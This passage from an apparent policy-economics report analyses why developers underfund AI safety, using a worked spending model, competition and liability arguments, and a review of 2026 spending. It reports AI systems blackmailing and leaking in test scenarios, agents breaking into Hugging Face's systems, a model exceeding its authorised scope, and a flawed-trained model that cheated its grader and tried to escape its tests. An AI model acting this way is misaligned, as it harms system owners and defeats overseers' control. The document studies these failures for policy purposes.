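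Wang and colleagues also found that a model which called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models on R-Judge's headline score. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. A small model from Meta came first for not completing harmful tasks but last at recognising harmless records. A customer who compared products on one safety score could easily choose badly, which makes it harder for the market to reward the safer developer.

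The researchers' most relevant finding concerns invented situations in which a model could resort to blackmail or leak information. Models with more general knowledge behaved worse there, in ways customers would not normally see, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. But they did better at retail customer-service tasks, a skill customers pay for (0.60). The sample is small and the researchers ran each model only once, so this result is only a warning.

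However, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also reports preliminary evidence of this kind from several independent benchmarks, with more capable models easier to attack or more likely to misbehave unprompted. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more hopeful result: training aimed specifically at safety made agents substantially less vulnerable than growth in capability alone would predict. Spending on safety seems to bring a benefit that spending on capability does not, so it matters whether anyone has a reason to fund safety work.

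### Two mistakes in sorting

It is easy to misclassify a project by relying on its label. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people count work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Companies under public pressure have a reason to apply the label broadly, and so do researchers applying for safety grants. In one case, Google DeepMind reported scores on a set of questions about bias as a safety result, although the set's creators had included those questions only for comparison and the scores mostly rose with model capability.

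Relying on labels also misses relevant work. Delaney and colleagues searched for papers partly by safety terms in their titles, and their count missed DeepMind's research on how AI agents cooperate. A funder who relied on labels might pay both for work a developer would have done anyway and for work a developer was already doing under another name. It is safer to ask who would benefit if the project succeeded, and whether a developer would notice if it stopped.

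The other mistake is to assume that researchers can charge for a method they have published. The safety-benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) were often unsure whether anyone used their benchmarks, and developers can't charge users they don't know about. So even if a benchmark is commercially valuable to the industry, the next one may not find a funder.

A free method can still support a paid product or service, which is how some safety start-ups hope to earn money. For example, a university might publish the design of a device that records what a data centre's chips are doing, for use under an AI treaty. A manufacturer could sell the device to governments once they had signed the treaty, but the university would still have needed a grant to design it.

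## Working out how much safety a developer would pay for by itself

A developer has a reason to spend on safety beyond what customers will pay for, because a disaster could bankrupt it. How much more it would spend depends on how much it could lose, how likely it thinks a disaster is, and how far spending lowers the risk. A small model combines these three factors.

### One developer and one disaster

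Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, imagined a criminal using one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He assumed Anthropic was worth $800 billion. The company could not lose more than that, so the other $4.2 trillion would not affect its decisions. Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent such disasters. Baker (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* that the incentive is large but smaller than society needs, and that one can calculate the difference.

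The model below uses Ball's two figures. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true chance of such a disaster or what it would cost to reduce it. Let s be the developer's spending on safety, p₀ the chance of the disaster if it spends nothing, and V the most it can lose. Spending reduces the chance to p₀e^(−s/k), where k measures how expensive safety is. Each time the developer spends another k, the remaining chance falls by about 63%. The developer wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, so it minimises

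s + p₀e^(−s/k)V.

It stops when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens at

s = k ln(p₀V/k).

Suppose p₀ is 1%, k is $1 billion and V is $800 billion. The expected loss without any safety spending is $8 billion, so the developer spends $1 billion × ln 8 = $2.08 billion. This cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.125%.

Society should count the full harm, L, instead of V. If L is $5 trillion, the best amount to spend on safety is $1 billion × ln 50 = $3.91 billion, which leaves a 0.02% chance of the harm.

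So without any law or grant, the developer spends more than half of what society would want, but leaves a chance of disaster more than six times as high as society's preferred spending would. On this curve, every further $0.69 billion halves the chance, so the missing $1.83 billion would have reduced the expected harm from $6.25 billion to $1 billion.

Comparing budgets can make a serious shortfall in safety look mild, because the difference in risk grows much faster than the difference in spending. If the disaster did $50 trillion of damage, society would want to spend $6.21 billion, about three times what the developer spends, but the developer would leave a risk 62.5 times as high as society would accept.

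Baker thinks even $800 billion overstates what the company can lose, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish before it had paid that much, so he caps the loss at $400 billion. In the model above, this cuts the developer's spending to $1.39 billion and doubles the remaining chance to 0.25%. Baker's own calculation starts from a 1-in-10,000 chance and assumes much cheaper safety. In it, the company spends $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. These amounts are less than 1% of the ones above, so neither model's dollar figures can serve as estimates.

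The developer also acts on its own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. If it puts the chance below 0.125%, its optimal spending under the formula is zero. A developer that sincerely puts the chance at 0.1% would spend nothing by itself, while society, using the same estimate, would want $1.61 billion of safety work. A bad result from independent testing before release might move the developer from spending nothing to spending billions.

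### When developers share what they learn

Now suppose there are four such developers, each with a 1% chance of causing its own $5 trillion disaster. They publish all their safety research, and every finding protects all four equally. Each developer still considers only its own possible loss, so each stops paying once the group's combined spending reaches $2.08 billion. They might contribute $520 million each, or one might pay the full amount while the others pay nothing.

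| Who decides | Combined spending | Remaining chance at each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer separately | $2.08 billion | 0.125% |
| The four developers jointly | $3.47 billion | 0.031% |
| Society | $5.30 billion | 0.005% |

If the four developers decided jointly, they would count possible losses of $3.2 trillion, while society would count harm of $20 trillion. Cooperation within the industry would therefore close a little under half of the shortfall in safety spending. The rest would remain because most of the harm falls on outsiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers one way to bring about such cooperation, a compulsory insurer owned by the developers, which would in effect be a joint venture in safety research.

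When developers act separately, the one with the most to lose determines how much they spend in total. If one could lose $1.6 trillion, it would spend $2.77 billion by itself and the others would add nothing. Eight developers that could each lose $400 billion would spend only $1.39 billion combined. An industry with a few very large companies may therefore pay for more shared research than one with many smaller companies.

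In this model, a donor can also fund good research without making the world any safer. Suppose a foundation gives $1 billion to the same public research. The developers would then spend only $1.08 billion before stopping, which is $1 billion less than they would have spent otherwise, so the risk would not change. This complete crowding out would continue until the foundation had spent $2.08 billion. Real developers would not adjust so exactly, and the result disappears if the foundation pays for work that the developers would not have funded.

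### How much depends on the curve

All these figures depend on the assumption that each further $1 billion removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. That may be optimistic if researchers solve the easiest problems first and the rest are much harder.

Tsoy uses a power law, in which the improvement slows down more sharply. Researchers have found this pattern when they train AI models on more data, and Tsoy notes that an economic model of computer security used the same form in 2002. A simple version reduces the chance of disaster to p₀/(1 + s/k). The first dollar reduces the risk as much as before, but later dollars reduce it less. Under this version, the developer spends $1.83 billion and leaves a 0.35% chance of disaster, while society would spend $6.07 billion and leave 0.14%. The developer spends 30% of the ideal amount, down from 53%, but the remaining risk is only 2.5 times what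 it would be with ideal spending.

The economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) includes a part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. If half of the original 1% risk cannot be removed and the other half follows the first curve, the developer's spending would leave a risk of 0.625% and society's would leave 0.52%. Society would still spend more than twice as much as the developer, but most of the original risk would remain either way.

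On all three curves, the developer spends too little because it counts a smaller loss than society does. The size of the shortfall differs greatly from curve to curve, and nobody has measured the right curve for catastrophic risks. Researchers can count how often a chatbot gives bad advice before and after more training, but they can't do this for a disaster that has never happened.

### Competition between developers

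The calculation so far includes only the money a developer spends on safety, but a developer in a race also loses time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, analyzed how this affects the developer's incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

The maker of an ordinary product would spend the right amount on safety if everyone knew exactly how dangerous the product was and the maker paid for all the harm it caused. AI is far from this ideal. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model any more than airline passengers can judge aviation software, and developers don't fully understand their own models.

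Competition makes matters worse if the first company to release a product earns the most. When one developer cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals cut theirs to catch up, and they all end up in about the same positions as before, with more dangerous products.

In the worked model, suppose each dollar of safety work delays the release enough to lose the developer another dollar of sales to rivals. Safety then costs the developer twice as much, so it spends $1.39 billion instead of $2.08 billion, and the remaining chance of disaster doubles to 0.25%. Society's ideal stays at $3.91 billion, because rivals gain the sales the developer loses. Delay matters especially for independent testing, where a few weeks off the market may cost the developer far more than the testers' fee.

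Askell and colleagues treat this as a problem of trust. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion if both are careful and $5 billion if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns $12 billion and its careful rival earns $2 billion. Each earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. But suppose customers punish carelessness, so that a developer that is careless alone earns only $9 billion. A developer can then expect to earn more by being careful, but only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will be careful too. Anything that lets developers check on one another, including tests by outsiders, can therefore make all of them safer.

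Other industries have tried self-regulation, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues report that the American nuclear industry's own plant inspection body has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, do not race each other into selling unsafe medicines. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure already make drug companies bear much more of the cost of unsafe products.

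The argument depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and often does better. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios.

### Competition between the businesses that use AI

In Tsoy's model, competition has almost the opposite effect, because the competitors are the businesses that buy an AI model, and nobody races to release a product first. Each business can add its own safety training to the provider's.

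A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take customers from other agencies. The agency counts these customers as a gain, but the industry gains nothing when a customer switches agencies, so each agency does more safety training than would be best for their joint profits. If there are five agencies with fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry, by Tsoy's formulas. On the simple power-law curve, the agencies then collect 53% more safety data than would maximise their joint profits.

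However, fiercer competition also reduces the profits that each business can protect by avoiding accidents, and Tsoy finds that adding competitors can reduce the total amount of safety training.

When the provider does more safety training, the agencies do less of their own, so in the model the extra training makes the chatbots no safer until it exceeds what the agencies would have achieved by themselves. This is the same crowding out as with the foundation's grant. If the agencies instead use a free AI model that anyone can download, overall safety is generally lower, because no provider has a reason to do extra training for all of them.

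Tsoy also considers harm to consumers that no company pays for. Counting this harm usually raises the best level of safety training. But if training can't prevent most of the harm, the best response may be to sell less of the product rather than spend more on making it safer.

The two papers suggest that competition improves safety when mistakes quickly hurt the business that makes them, but harms it when precautions delay a release and the damage falls on others. Training agents to stay within their instructions mostly fits the first case. If each dollar of that training produced 50 cents in extra sales, the developer in the worked model would spend $2.77 billion, and the remaining chance of disaster would be half as high as before. Independent testing is closer to the second case. The model's developer would spend nothing on methods of verifying a treaty, because it loses almost nothing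 if they do not exist.

### How much society should spend

Jones asks how much a country should spend if AI might kill everyone. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a death rate of roughly 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP.

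In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction within about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones counts only people who are already alive, and finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. He then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of all runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it.

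The size of these percentages is doubtful. Jones values the removal of all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to 158% of one year's GDP, which is more than it is worth paying to remove only part of the risk. The paper, a draft from March 2025, appears to measure the benefit in years of income and the cost in decades of income. If both were measured in years, spending a year's GDP would buy a benefit worth about 30% of that amount. Even the first dollar would return only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend in the main case would be zero.

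Safety work could still be a good investment. Eliminating the removable risk would be worth about $17 trillion to the United States, so a $10 billion programme that removed 1% of it would be worth about $170 billion. But this depends on whether such programmes exist, and Jones's assumption about what spending a year's GDP would achieve is a guess. A funder will learn more from an estimate of what a particular project can do than from a national spending target.

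*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similar view of the stakes in a different way. In its model, a government that cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a tiny long-run risk of extinction, especially if it is patient and expects AI to bring fast growth. This result also measures what safety is worth, but not how much safety the government's spending would buy.

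Jones does not model what developers would spend on safety by themselves, but he writes in his conclusion that their actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

### Would the owners' own danger be enough?

Some people object that the worst disasters are not really externalities. If AI killed everyone, the developer's owners and staff would die too, so they have a reason to prevent it even without a law or a grant. Askell and colleagues partly agree. They write that a company will not treat a widespread harm as external if it also affects the company or its customers, but may still give the harm too little weight.

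To test the objection in the worked model, suppose a developer has 10,000 owners and employees and adds $10 million to V for each of their lives. V rises from $800 billion to $900 billion. The developer spends $2.20 billion instead of $2.08 billion, and the remaining chance of disaster falls from 0.125% to 0.11%. Very rich owners might value their own lives far more highly. If that added $1 trillion to V instead of $100 billion, the developer would spend $2.89 billion and the remaining chance of disaster would be 0.056%.

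But if the disaster is human extinction, the harm to society is also much greater than $5 trillion. At $10 million each, the lives of Americans alone are worth about $3,400 trillion. Even if its owners were very rich, the developer would leave a risk nearly 1,900 times as high as the risk left by a society that counted all those lives. The owners face the same danger as everyone else but receive a much larger share of the profits, so they can be attracted to a gamble that is terrible for the public.

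The objection also assumes that people who recognise a risk of extinction will work harder to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that they may work less hard. A purely selfish person treats a 1% chance of extinction exactly like a 1% chance that only he will die. Either risk makes him less patient, because he is less likely to be alive to enjoy what he saves today. People who care about their descendants worry less about their own death than about extinction, which would also kill their children. Learning about the risk of extinction gives both kinds of people a reason to spend more now and invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction.

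This effect is real, but a larger risk also leaves more to prevent, which is why spending rises with p₀ in the worked model. Growiec and Prettner's argument shows that fear of extinction need not lead to more safety work, but it doesn't show that this fear generally leads to less.

How much a developer would give up for safety also depends on how much it can reduce the risk by itself. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, describes a cynical explanation for why people build it anyway. They assume that someone else will build it if they don't, and that they might as well get rich first. The page says that such explanations oversimplify human psychology, but that this one has a grain of truth. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if every developer carries on and 9% if one of them stops. The owners of that one would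 give up their whole business to reduce their own risk of death by one percentage point.

This argument explains why self-preservation might not make a developer stop. It is less persuasive when applied to safety research that causes no delay, because that research makes the developer's own model less dangerous whatever its rivals do. Owners who take extinction seriously therefore have a selfish reason to pay for some of this research, and even to share the results with competitors. But they would pay only for the value of protecting themselves, which is very small compared with the value of protecting everyone. Owners who think the risk is negligible don't have even this selfish reason.

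### The comparison with drugs

The imaginary drug company could recover only a third of its costs, so it did nothing. The AI developer in the main example does over half of the safety work society would want. This is partly because a drug helps no one until its whole research budget has been spent, while a developer can buy safety a little at a time and stop when buying more no longer pays.

The more important difference is that AI developers sell to banks and software companies, which can afford to pay for safety. A donor can solve much of the drug company's problem by paying on behalf of poor patients. Giving the developers' customers more money would do little, because they would still have no reason to pay to protect strangers. AI safety work is underfunded because developers, when deciding how much to spend on it, don't count most of the harm to outsiders or most of the value of their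 research to other developers.

These two causes need different remedies. A law that makes developers pay for more of the harm, such as through liability or compulsory insurance, would raise V towards L. But four developers acting separately would still ignore one another's losses. Correcting that requires joint funding, or a government or foundation that pays for research the developers would not buy alone.

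Askell and colleagues' explanation of why drug companies are cautious suggests that the safety testing of medicines for rich patients is a closer parallel. Those patients can pay, but they cannot tell from looking at a tablet whether it will damage their liver. Drug companies fund large trials to find out, without help from donors, because regulators will not let them sell the medicine untested.

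## Checking what AI developers have paid for so far

The worked model predicts that a developer will pay for safety work that protects its own business, pay too little for research its competitors can also use, and pay nothing for treaty verification. Developers' research papers, promises and accounts provide a rough check on these predictions.

Checking what AI developers have paid for means separating new safety spending from revenue given up for safety and from product promotion. New safety spending is money, staff or computing power that a developer moves into safety work. A developer that delays a product for safety reasons gives up revenue, even if its safety budget stays the same. Product promotion mainly helps a developer win customers, though it may also make some people safer.

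### Research papers as a clue to spending

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and three colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. With a language model's help, the researchers classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and privacy.

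Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half the paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had more citations for safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities.

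The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, most of which takes place before customers start to use a model, and published little about what happens afterwards. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas of risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' output, and 217 university papers, or 6%, so the universities neglected these subjects too. Only six company papers dealt with effects on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

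The breakdown by subject somewhat supports the commercial prediction. Paying customers soon notice invented facts and coding errors, and the companies published almost as many papers on such inaccuracies as the universities did (24 compared with 28), although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. On misinformation, which often hurts people who are not the developer's customers, the universities published 53 papers and the companies 8. But the gap was about as large on medicine (53 compared with 9), which doesn't fit the prediction, because hospitals would surely pay for a more reliable model. The numbers are small, and this kind of search misses papers that use other words.

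None of these counts measures how much the companies spent. One paper may take a few months of a student's time, while another requires training a large model. Developers also pay for safety work that they never write up. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, for example, though both are routine parts of commercial chatbots. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But the researchers suggest that DeepMind may be holding back results for competitive reasons, and a company that does this could publish less even while spending more.

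The data also has gaps. The collection apparently lacks the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, whose work turned human feedback into a product. Its 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

Papers are better evidence of what developers share. Company researchers helped write 383 of the safety and reliability papers, which competitors can read for free. Developers therefore produce some public goods, although papers can also help them recruit researchers and impress customers.

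### Promises and reversals before July 2026

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI pledged the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the pledge and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team and folded it into its wider research (Goldman, 2024, citing Bloomberg). Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in a later Fortune article, 2024).

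How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. One person said the company never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year, according to Quartz. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the smaller promise, 5% of the 2023 amount, would be only about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year. The team received 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation. If that second-hand figure is right, OpenAI failed to keep even the smaller promise in its first year.

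Any computing power the team did receive was safety spending. But the episode suggests that research on future systems is vulnerable when it competes for chips with products that customers will buy this year. It does not show that OpenAI's total safety spending fell, because the company may have kept funding alignment in other teams.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started a joint fund in October 2023. It totals just over $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund*, a page by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the four companies founded. The fund supports independent research and outside testing, and has made two rounds of grants. This is new safety spending, and this kind of cooperation could correct for spillovers. However, several philanthropies also contributed, so the companies paid for only part of the fund. The fund is also tiny by the industry's standards. Anthropic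 spent about $10 million on computing every five hours in the first half of 2026, or $8.95 billion in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change did not shrink any safety budget, because the promise had committed Anthropic to forgo revenue rather than spend money. But the new condition reflects the race that Askell and colleagues described.

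Anthropic nevertheless accepted some expensive delays soon afterwards. In April it paused changes to its training environments (the practice tasks its models train on and the rules for scoring them) for about a month so that it could find and repair faulty ones. It also began a company-wide effort to improve security. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Most teams had finished by early summer.

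The engineers' time spent on security, at least, was new safety spending, and postponing features meant forgoing revenue. Anthropic had a strong private motive, since it had built a model valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month for the same reason. One would expect these choices from a company protecting its main asset.

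### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had also entered outside systems without permission.

OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training. By the end of August it had restarted the outside tests and most of the training. During the pause it built software that detects when a model is trying to escape from a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person.

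The software is new safety spending, while the delays are mostly forgone revenue. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%, a month's delay would cost the company about $380 million in revenue, based on its sales pace of about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. No safety budget would include that loss. But not every pause adds to safety work. While Anthropic's outside hacking tests were suspended, independent testers could learn less about its models.

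In September OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI lost revenue by shelving it, but perhaps not much, because businesses might have been reluctant to buy an agent with this fault and the company could keep selling the previous version.

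OpenAI's largest announced commitment, made on 3 September, was $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support, for organisations that run essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* lists water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks among the first recipients. OpenAI had introduced the tools, called Daybreak, in May, two months before the break-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

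This is largely product promotion, because it brings new users to a product OpenAI already offered. It may still do a lot of good, since small water utilities are likely victims of AI-assisted hacking and can seldom afford good defences. But the money does not make OpenAI's own agents any more likely to follow their instructions.

The programme may also cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. If OpenAI's costs are similar, and if the $1 billion is based on the tools' normal price, providing them would cost about $150 million. But if OpenAI is short of chips and could have sold the same capacity to someone else, it is giving up closer to $1 billion in revenue.

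Both companies also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company and check its safety practices. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will admit the evaluators but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026).

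These are still only promises, but they will become safety spending if the companies give the evaluators staff time and access, and will cost revenue if a bad finding delays a release. It makes commercial sense for a developer to admit evaluators even if its competitors don't, but to refuse to slow down alone, because a slowdown would cost it far more in sales.

### What the accounts leave out

A funder would learn more from a developer's safety budget than from its announcements, but developers do not publish comparable safety budgets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned share sale, made its finances much easier to study. Tom's Hardware used the filing to break down the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers took at most $2.38 billion, or 27%. Training, research and the company's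 own use of its models took at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

These totals don't separate safety research from other spending. They are compatible with safety receiving 1% of the computing bill, or about $90 million in six months, and also with it receiving 20%, or about $1.8 billion. Gan's economic model assumes that safety gets 5% of a developer's computing power, but this is an assumption in a scenario, not an estimate of what developers do.

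Even an exact budget would leave out part of the cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and it says that demand exceeds its supply of chips. If it moved $100 million of computing from average customers to safety, it could therefore lose about $680 million in sales. Taking the chips from research on more capable models would not reduce sales at first, but would delay better products. In Gan's model, a developer with Anthropic's finances could reduce risk at a lower cost to its customers by taking some of the chips from that research. A developer might not choose that source, however, because it also has to consider its competitors.

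Counting safety staff doesn't solve the problem either, because a developer could use its models to do more safety work with fewer people. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Other companies describe activities without giving amounts. For example, Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a passage on "investments in advanced AI safety R&D" that names a laboratory and a research challenge but no sum.

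Better disclosure would start with yearly figures for staff, computing and outside contracts, under shared definitions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* already sorts its safety goals into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and these could serve as headings. Work that also improves the product would need a separate line. Otherwise a developer could inflate its safety budget by including most of its training from human feedback.

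Developers would also need to say how much they paid outside testers, what access they gave them, and what share of their research they published. The first two would show who pays for independent testing, and the last would indicate how much of the spending creates spillovers. An auditor would have to check how developers sorted their spending. A cloud provider can see whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, as Gan points out, because the same project can serve both purposes.

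Several years of such figures would be better evidence than any single budget of whether foundation grants crowd out developers' own spending. If a developer cut its spending on a subject whenever foundations gave grants for it, the cuts would appear in the accounts. The figures could not show whether the spending was enough.

### Announcements and temporary measures

Adding up the announcements overstates what developers have paid for. The total will include chips that the Superalignment team never received and discounts on tools that OpenAI was already offering. It may also include charity, such as the shares Anthropic has issued to a public benefit subsidiary, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at just under 5% of the company. A safer method is to count an amount only once it has reached the people doing the work, and then to ask whether the developer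 would have spent it anyway.

News reports can also mislead funders about when spending began. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move of 150 engineers to security as news from the end of August. Anthropic says the move was part of the effort that began in early April, and that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work before the July incidents. A funder who read only the news report would think the break-in prompted spending that came before it, and might expect the engineers to stay in security.

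The pauses after July were also temporary. Visible failures seem to make developers spend more, but the extra spending may fade with the publicity. The monitoring software and new rules for tests are more likely to last, since they cost less to keep than to build. A funder could check a year later whether the developer still uses them on every new model and whether the staff who worked on them have gone back to product work.

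### The record on the three pieces of work

The evidence that developers pay is strongest for training agents to stay within their instructions. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in over 10% of its training environments, including some that let a model earn a high score by cheating. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on biological weapons if this would satisfy its grader. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

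Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this work, but the spending was not enough to prevent the July incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the problem, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot complete within the rules. A funder can be fairly confident that developers will keep paying for this work, but not that they will find the worst faults in time.

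Developers have been more open about the access they give independent testers than about any money they pay them. American and British government institutes test Anthropic's safeguards, and the company says their work has materially improved its security. METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed OpenAI's incident and is due to review Anthropic's. These arrangements give outsiders a larger role, but developers still decide who gets access.

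The July incidents have also made testing more expensive. Before organisations test its less restricted models, Anthropic now asks them to try to break out of their own test environments, ideally at length. It also asks them to monitor every run as it happens. These are sensible precautions, but smaller testing groups may struggle to afford them, and Anthropic announced no money to help. A foundation considering a grant to such a group should ask whether the developer will pay for the extra work it requests.

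In the same post, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" of AI development across the industry. Verifying an agreement between companies would use some of the same methods as verifying a treaty between governments, such as monitoring chips. But Anthropic did not offer to pay for developing these methods, and neither did OpenAI when it promised $1 billion for cyberdefence. A developer may be funding such work privately, but none has said so, which fits the model's prediction that developers would spend nothing on treaty verification.

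## Checking whether liability, insurance and audit laws create paying customers

Developers have paid mostly for safety work that protects their own business. The law can give them a reason to pay for more by making them bear the cost of harm to other people, either through the courts after an accident or beforehand, by requiring them to buy insurance or an audit. Anyone who can lower these costs then has a product to sell to developers.

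### Liability and its limits

Suppose criminals use a developer's model to defraud people who are not its customers, and the expected losses are $200 million a year. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would prevent nearly all of them. Without liability, the developer gains nothing by installing it. If courts make the developer compensate every victim, installing the safeguard saves the developer about $150 million a year after paying for it.

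That incentive disappears if most victims can't show whose model the criminals used. If only one in five can, the expected bill is $40 million, and the safeguard costs more than it saves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the decline of American newsrooms as an extreme case, because advertising, changing business models and social media algorithms all contributed and nobody could say whom to sue. Delay can also weaken the incentive, because the company responsible may no longer exist when the claims arrive. People who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later.

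Liability also weakens when the harm exceeds what the company owns, as in the worked model. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster. The expected harm is again $200 million a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $10 million, so it won't pay $50 million for a safeguard. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Cristian Trout's insurance paper cites strong evidence of this effect in studies of pollution.

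A $20 billion claim would no longer ruin the largest AI developers. In 2025, Trout thought a claim of that size could bankrupt many AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at more than $40 billion a year. It still could not come close to paying for a cyberattack that caused $5 trillion in damage.

Whether liability creates paying customers also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, which courts judge largely by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If no developer uses the $50 million safeguard, a court may not consider a developer careless for leaving it out. So a negligence rule can bring the worst developer up to the industry's standard while giving the industry little reason to raise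 that standard.

### What an insurer could add

Compulsory insurance would replace the start-up's small chance of ruin with a yearly premium. An insurer that covered the full $20 billion would have to charge about $200 million a year plus its costs. If it waived most of that premium for a start-up with the safeguard, the start-up would buy the safeguard.

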